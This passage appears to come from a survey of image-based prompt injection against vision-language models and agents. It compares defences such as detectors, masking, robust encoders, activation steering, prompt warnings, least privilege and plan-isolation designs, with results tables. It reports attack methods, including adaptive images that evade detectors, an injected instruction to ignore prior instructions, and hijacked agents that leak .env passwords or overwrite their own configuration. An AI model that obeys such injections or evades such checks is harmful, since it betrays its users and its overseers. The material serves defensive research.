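Nasr and colleagues also defeated MELON, a detector that resembles AVERT's second check. MELON replaces the user's request with a request for a summary, runs the agent again, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. Attackers who knew how MELON worked told the model to ignore the injection whenever it was writing a summary, and succeeded 95% of the time.

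Few researchers have tested image detectors against adaptive attacks. *JailGuard* reports such a test only for text. In ScaleGuard's test, the attackers retrained their image generator once. Nguyen and colleagues ran a stronger test of AVERT on Qwen2-VL, in which the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. Images optimised to survive AVERT's removal of unusual directions succeeded in 23% to 26% of cases, compared with 75% to 84% without the defence.

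When the attacker also tried to stay below both alarm thresholds, the images mostly stopped working, even on the undefended model. Images meant to work across many questions never succeeded. Of 48 images that each targeted a single question, 8 worked without AVERT and 7 with it, so nearly all of the few attacks that still worked got past the detector. This is better than the older detectors did, but the result comes from the designers' own attacks on one small model, and stronger attacks may succeed more often.

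The table compares the routes. For text, the best check still requires a judgement about intent once the scanner has found the words.

| Route | What a person sees | What a scanner sees | Best available check | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Words that seem irrelevant | The same words | OCR or a VLM, followed by a judgement of intent | Commands worded like routine notices |
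| Faint, slanted or tiny text | Little or nothing | Some or all of the words, depending on the software | Contrast stretching, separate colours and enlarged tiles | Letters lost in texture, or a scanner that reads less than the target |
| Symbols and puzzles | Icons or a game | No suspicious phrase | A VLM that interprets the picture | The scanner may not solve the puzzle |
| Text revealed by shrinking | An ordinary picture | The text, but only at some sizes | Scan the exact pixels the model receives | The scanner and the model use different sizes |
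| Transparency | A different picture | Both pictures, on suitable backgrounds | Compare several backgrounds with the stored colours | Harmless logos can also change |
| Metadata | Nothing in a normal viewer | Every field as text | List and validate the fields | Captions can contain any sentence |
| Optimised noise | Faint grain, a patch or nothing unusual | No words | Test what the model's answer depends on | False alarms and noise designed to pass the test |

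## Which defences hold, and at what cost?

A developer can apply defences against image injection to the image's pixels, the vision encoder, the language model, the prompt, or the software that carries out the model's commands. Most defences lower the chance that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Controls in the software can also limit the damage when it does.

### Altering the pixels

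Optimised noise relies on precise pixel values, so one defence that needs little computation is to disturb them before the model receives the image. Yang and colleagues tried five defences against CrossMPI, their own noise attack. One randomly resizes and pads the image, one rotates it slightly, and one applies JPEG compression. SmoothVLM gives the model several randomly masked copies and combines the answers. DPS gives it parts of the image and adds a corrective prompt.

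The table shows CrossMPI's success rates, in per cent, on everyday photographs. The researchers optimised the noise on the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4.

| Defence | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) | InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 | BLIVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 91 |
| Resizing and padding | 14 | 5 | 18 | 25 | 22 |
| Rotation | 23 | 10 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| JPEG compression | 13 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
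| SmoothVLM | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPS | 53 | 32 | 15 | 0 | 47 |

Resizing and rotation both stopped most of the attacks, even though CrossMPI's optimisation already included scaling and rotation. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe this protection as limited. The defences did less well on the other two sets of photographs, where attack success rates were still up to 25% with JPEG compression and up to 72% with DPS.

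CrossMPI's optimisation did not include JPEG compression or masking, so those rows test the defences against an attacker who doesn't expect them. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) similarly assumed an attacker who had the model's weights but didn't know that the user would apply strong random changes to each image. Under attack, those changes raised an ordinary model's performance from near zero to about the level of models with specially trained encoders. As described earlier, an attacker who knows about such changes can prepare for them.

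Defences such as compression and blurring work poorly against written instructions. They stop a legible sentence only by making it unreadable, along with any small print the user may have asked about.

### Voting over masked copies

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SmoothVLM, a defence against adversarial patches. It makes N copies of an image, blacks out a random share of the pixels in each, and runs the model on each one. If most of the answers are free of the attack, it returns one of those.

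If masking defeats the attack on a single copy with probability α, the chance that at least half the copies are safe is

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and an α of 0.8, the chance is 99.4%. With an α of 0.4 it is only 37%, slightly worse than using one copy. Voting therefore helps only if masking already works more often than not.

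With ten copies, the attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Sun and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knew about the masking and optimised the patch over random masks. That attack almost always failed, even after 8,000 optimisation steps. They suggest that the optimisation is too hard when the model has to produce a whole sequence of tokens, but an attacker with more computing power or a better method might do better.

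The SmoothVLM paper also states that the defence remains vulnerable to faint noise across the whole image, because adaptive versions of that attack proved very hard to stop. CrossMPI uses this kind of noise, and its near-zero success in the table is probably due more to the attack not being adapted to the defence than to the defence's strength.

The defence takes 10 to 20 model runs per image, plus a judge. In the published definition, the judge compares each answer with the attacker's target text, which a real defender wouldn't have, so a working product would need another way to recognise a bad answer. Masking also removes real content, and the answers recovered the meaning of the original image in about 67% to 95% of cases, depending on the settings.

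### Training a sturdier encoder

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it is still learning. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied it to the CLIP encoder used in LLaVA. For each training image x, their method, FARE, looks for the altered version z that changes the encoder's output most, then adjusts the encoder to reduce that change:

minimise Σ max ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖₂², where every pixel of z is within ε of x.

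Here f is the encoder in training and f₀ is the original CLIP. Because the new encoder produces nearly the same vectors as CLIP for clean images, a developer can use it in an existing VLM without retraining the rest of the model. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

Schlarmann and colleagues then attacked LLaVA-1.5 with full access to each version of the encoder. In the first column of results, the attacker tried to force one of six exact sentences, with a budget of 4/255 and 10,000 optimisation steps. The other columns give accuracy on questions about photographs (VQAv2) and about text in photographs (TextVQA). In the last column, the attacker tried only to make the answers wrong, again with a budget of 4/255. All figures are percentages.

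| Encoder | Forced sentence | VQAv2, clean | TextVQA, clean | VQAv2, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100 | 74.5 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 2 | 71.7 | 31.9 | 23.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 0 | 68.3 | 27.6 | 30.5 |

The stronger version blocked all 150 attempts to force the model to output a chosen sentence, but the attacker could still cut accuracy on VQAv2 by more than half. It therefore protects much better against chosen commands than against wrong answers. On clean images, accuracy fell most on reading text, by about a quarter, which would be a serious loss for a product that handles invoices.

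FARE also protects less well when attackers can make larger changes to the image. In a test with 40 harmful requests, a jailbreak image with pixel changes of up to 64/255 of the full range led to harmful answers to 36 requests with the original encoder and 23 with FARE. Without an attack, the model with FARE gave harmful answers to 13.

FARE has to stay close to CLIP, which limits how robust it can become. Malik and colleagues dropped this requirement, used encoders trained at large scale on attacked image-caption pairs, and trained the rest of LLaVA to work with them. Under strong attacks, this improved question-answering accuracy by an average of 11.7% compared with FARE-style encoders. It also added 28 points on CIDEr, which measures how well captions match those written by people.

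Further adversarial training of the whole model added another 4.3% on questions. The same training made a model with an ordinary encoder worse on both clean and attacked images, so developers can't rely on adding adversarial training at the end if the encoder is still fragile.

The better encoders take much more computation to train. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes training CLIP on DataComp-1B, a huge collection of images from the internet, in three stages. The stages use images of 112, 224 and 336 pixels a side, and attack each batch with two, three and four gradient steps respectively. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the encoder, so an update to the weights takes roughly three to five times as much computation as usual.

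Training an image encoder to ignore small pixel changes probably does little against written instructions. Black letters on a white page are a large change, which the encoder has to preserve for the model to read text.

### Switching off an encoder's reading

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, took the opposite approach and removed part of CLIP's ability to read. They looked for attention heads that pass information from written words to the cls token, a summary vector that CLIP uses to match a picture with a caption. They ranked the heads by how much of their attention fell on lettering, then disabled them one at a time. They kept a change only if it reduced typographic attacks, and stopped when accuracy on ordinary photographs would have fallen by one percentage point. In the end, they disabled at most 10% of the heads.

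Dyslexify raised one large CLIP model's accuracy on photographs with a false label printed on them from 51.9% to 72.2%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell from 79.8% to 79.5%. On skin cancer images, added text cut a medical model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%. The method needs no retraining and does not increase running time.

The defence reduced accuracy at recognising words by 8 to 30 percentage points across five CLIP models. Hufe and colleagues recommend the altered models only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of being able to read. They might suit a skin scanner, but not an assistant that works with documents.

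Dyslexify may also do little for VLMs, because it protects only the cls token, while LLaVA and similar models use the vectors of individual patches, which still carry the text. Locating the words with OCR software and blurring them with a filter is simpler and did better in the same tests, raising the large CLIP model's accuracy to 75.1%. However, it requires running OCR on every image and fails on any text that the OCR misses.

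### Teaching the model whose instructions count

For products that must read, the model itself has to treat a sentence differently depending on who supplied it. Training for this can use pairs of answers to the same injected input, one that does what the user asked (y_u) and one that does what the attacker asked (y_a). A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log σ(β [log(p(y_u)/p₀(y_u)) − log(p(y_a)/p₀(y_a))]),

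where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the model before training, β a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the user's answer becomes more likely relative to the attacker's.

In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared this training with several other defences on Qwen2-VL-7B. Beside each picture, they placed a white block of text that told the model to ignore its other instructions and print a random string. The table gives the share of injections the model carried out, its accuracy on the user's question with and without an injection, and the extra time per image.

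| Defence | Injections carried out | Accuracy, injected | Accuracy, clean | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% | none |
| System prompt urging vigilance | 10.7% | 38.2% | 42.7% | 6 ms |
| Prompt to ignore text in the image | 31.5% | 24.5% | 49.4% | 2 ms |
| Random noise | 7.6% | 34.3% | 46.8% | 1 ms |
| Erasing the text with an image editor | 0.0% | 48.5% | 49.3% | 12.9 s |
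| Preference training | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% | none |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 3 ms |

Preference training stopped most injections, but accuracy on clean images fell by about 9 percentage points. Lu and colleagues suspect the training damaged the model's general ability to follow instructions. This was one training run on a small model, and a large developer with more varied data might avoid much of the loss. The data would need to include images, because in the experiments by Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar described earlier, training on typed conflicts carried over only partly to pictures.

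ARGUS leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while answering. Lu and colleagues recorded these while the model processed either the user's answer or the attacker's, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. It was nearly always right in most layers. For activations a, the classifier's score is w · a + b, and a positive score means that the model is following the injected instruction. ARGUS corrects the activations by

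a′ = a − αw, with α = max(0, (w · a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²),

where τ is a safety margin. If the score is 2 and τ is 1, the correction brings it to exactly −1. If the score is already below −1, α is zero and nothing changes.

A separate classifier first checks the input for an injection, so clean images pass through unaltered. After the model answers, another check replaces the answer with a refusal if the activations still match the attacker's task. Without that check, the model carried out 4.3% of the injections instead of 0.1%. The correction to the activations is also tuned to preserve accuracy, because changing them too much made the model worse at the user's task.

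The near-perfect result comes from a narrow test. The injections were worded differently in training and testing, but all were black text in a white block beside the picture, and every test injection was an instruction to print a string. Faint text, optimised noise and tool calls might produce different activations. Lu and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. An attacker who did could try to optimise an image that produces the answer they want while keeping the score negative. ARGUS also needs access to the model's activations, so only the company that runs the model can use it.

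### Warnings in the prompt

Telling a model to ignore instructions in images takes almost no effort, but the effect is unpredictable. Such a prompt stopped most injections on GPT-4V in the experiment by Kimura and colleagues. A similar prompt made Qwen2-VL-7B follow more injections, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the warning drew the smaller model's attention to the injected text.

Chen and colleagues tested prompts and other simple defences on current commercial models. They took the images that Repeat-After-Me had produced and measured how often they still caused the exact tool call. These are the success rates in per cent:

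| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Prompt: text in images is data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Prompt: call tools only at the user's request | 46 | 8 | 18 |
| JPEG compression | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Halving the resolution and restoring the size | 4 | 25 | 57 |
| OCR text with injections filtered out | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| Filtered OCR text plus a warning | 32 | 3 | 16 |
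| Unfiltered OCR text between two warnings | 21 | 6 | 5 |

Chen and colleagues tuned every image against the undefended model and did not adapt the attacks to any of these defences. The table therefore shows how well existing attacks work against a new defence. An attacker who could test and adjust images against the defended product would probably do better.

Part of each drop could also be luck, because the original search stopped at the first success, and the same image might fail on a second try even without a defence. This effect seems small for GPT-5.5, since 46% of the attacks still worked under one of the prompts. The other two models have no comparable result.

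No defence worked well on all three models. Halving the resolution nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but the attack still succeeded 57% of the time on Gemini. This matches the earlier tests of letter size, in which GPT-5.5 rarely followed very small text and Gemini usually did. Halving the resolution also means that any text in an image must be about twice as large to stay legible, an effect the table doesn't show.

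In the OCR defences, GPT-5-mini extracted the text, but the main model still received the image. Filtering the transcript therefore removed the injection from the text but not from the picture. Adding a warning not to follow instructions found only in the picture cut the attack success rate on Claude from 19% to 3%. The unfiltered version did best on GPT-5.5 and Gemini, although its transcript included the injection. The warnings appear to matter more than the filter, but their wording also differed between versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

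One example of an injection in the prompt about tool calls is a request to begin the response in a certain way, which is the standard wording of Repeat-After-Me. An attacker who learned of the prompt could therefore start with another wording from the attack library.

The OpenClaw test described earlier shows that attackers can adapt images to overcome a defence. Chen and colleagues optimised the images with the agent's own warnings in place, then sent them with a typed message that imitated the owner. The attack still succeeded in at least 90% of cases.

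### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

The defences described so far depend on a model working as intended. Least privilege, an old rule in computer security, limits a program to the access its current task needs. It works the same way whether the attacker used visible text, a scaling trick or optimised noise.

Several of the attacks described earlier relied on access that the user's task did not require. Ghostcommit copied passwords from a project's .env file, which an agent writing ordinary code rarely has to open. In the OpenClaw test, a stranger's message led the agent to overwrite its own configuration. If the operating system had blocked such changes during public conversations, the attack would have failed even if the attacker had fully controlled the model.

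Limiting what an agent can do can also reduce the damage from an attack without preventing it. Suppose an agent can pay only existing suppliers, up to £200 a day. An injection might still trigger a wrong payment, but it can't send money to a new account or empty the user's account. This is less convenient, because someone has to set the limits and the agent will sometimes stop halfway through a legitimate task.

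Asking the user to confirm consequential actions lets the agent keep more of its abilities. The theft of calendar data through Gemini CLI depended on a setting that skipped this step. Ordinary software should write the confirmation from the actual command, including the recipient and amount, because a summary by the model could repeat the attacker's false description. People who approve dozens of harmless actions a day may also stop reading the confirmations.

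Showing users the exact pixels that the model receives exposes scaling and transparency tricks. It doesn't expose optimised noise, and it does little against text that a person sees but ignores. ScaleGuard, described earlier, automates part of the comparison between image sizes, but it makes errors.

### Keeping the image out of the plan

A stricter design prevents untrusted content from choosing the actions at all. Willison proposed a version in 2023, known as the dual-model pattern. One model has tools but never reads untrusted material, and another reads the material but has no tools. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the amount on an invoice to the company's usual supplier:

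1. The planning model receives only the typed request. It writes the steps: read the amount, look up the supplier's account in the company's records, and pay.
2. The reading model receives the image and returns an amount.
3. Ordinary software checks that the answer is a number and passes it to the payment tool. The planning model never reads it.

An instruction in the invoice to unlock a door has no effect, because the plan contains no such step and the reading model can't add one. However, the reading model can still pass on a false amount from the invoice.

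In CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, the planning model writes its steps as a small program, which a special interpreter runs. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this against a policy before each tool call. If the account number came from the invoice instead of the company's records, the policy could block the payment or require approval.

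The system guarantees that an image can't add actions to the plan or send data where the policy forbids it, even if the model that reads the image follows every injected instruction. This guarantee depends on a sound interpreter and a correct policy. Somebody has to write that policy, and the system needs more model calls and engineering than a simple agent.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the reading model's output is true. An attacker can still cause a false caption for a user's photograph or a wrong answer when a hospital asks whether a scan contains a lesion, because these attacks involve no forbidden tool call to block. Protection against wrong answers has to come from the encoder, the model, or a person who looks at the picture.

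The design is also less suited to agents that operate a computer. Such an agent has to read the screen before it knows where to click, so a planner can't fix every step in advance. The planner could include branches for likely events, such as a cookie notice appearing, but an attacker could then draw a fake notice to make the agent take that branch.

### Better training or better design?

One view is that training will eventually make successful injections rare. Plain written instructions already failed every time against Claude Opus 4.7 in Chen and colleagues' tool-call test. Training also helps with problems a strict design does not solve, including false captions and agents that must react to a screen. If successful injections became rare enough, most attackers would switch to easier targets.

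The opposing view is that a low average success rate does not limit the harm. Attacks found by search succeeded against the same Claude model in nearly half of cases, and adaptive attacks broke most of the text defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. If training cuts the success rate to 0.1% and an agent service receives 10,000 malicious images a year, about ten attacks will still succeed. A limit of £200 per attack would keep the expected loss to at most £2,000, but without a limit the loss depends on what is in the ten accounts.

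Repeated attempts also matter when reading the robustness figures that developers publish with new models, because a persistent attacker can still have a good chance of succeeding overall when the success rate per attempt is low. These figures are most useful when developers report how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt to the safeguards, and whether the payload was in an image or in typed text. The last detail matters because results for typed injections alone are weak evidence of how well a model resists injections in screenshots.

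For payments, deletions and access to secrets, the case for limits outside the model is stronger, because those limits hold even against attacks nobody has tested. Computer-use agents are the hardest to protect. They need broad access and must act on what the screen shows, so they depend most on the model's own resistance.
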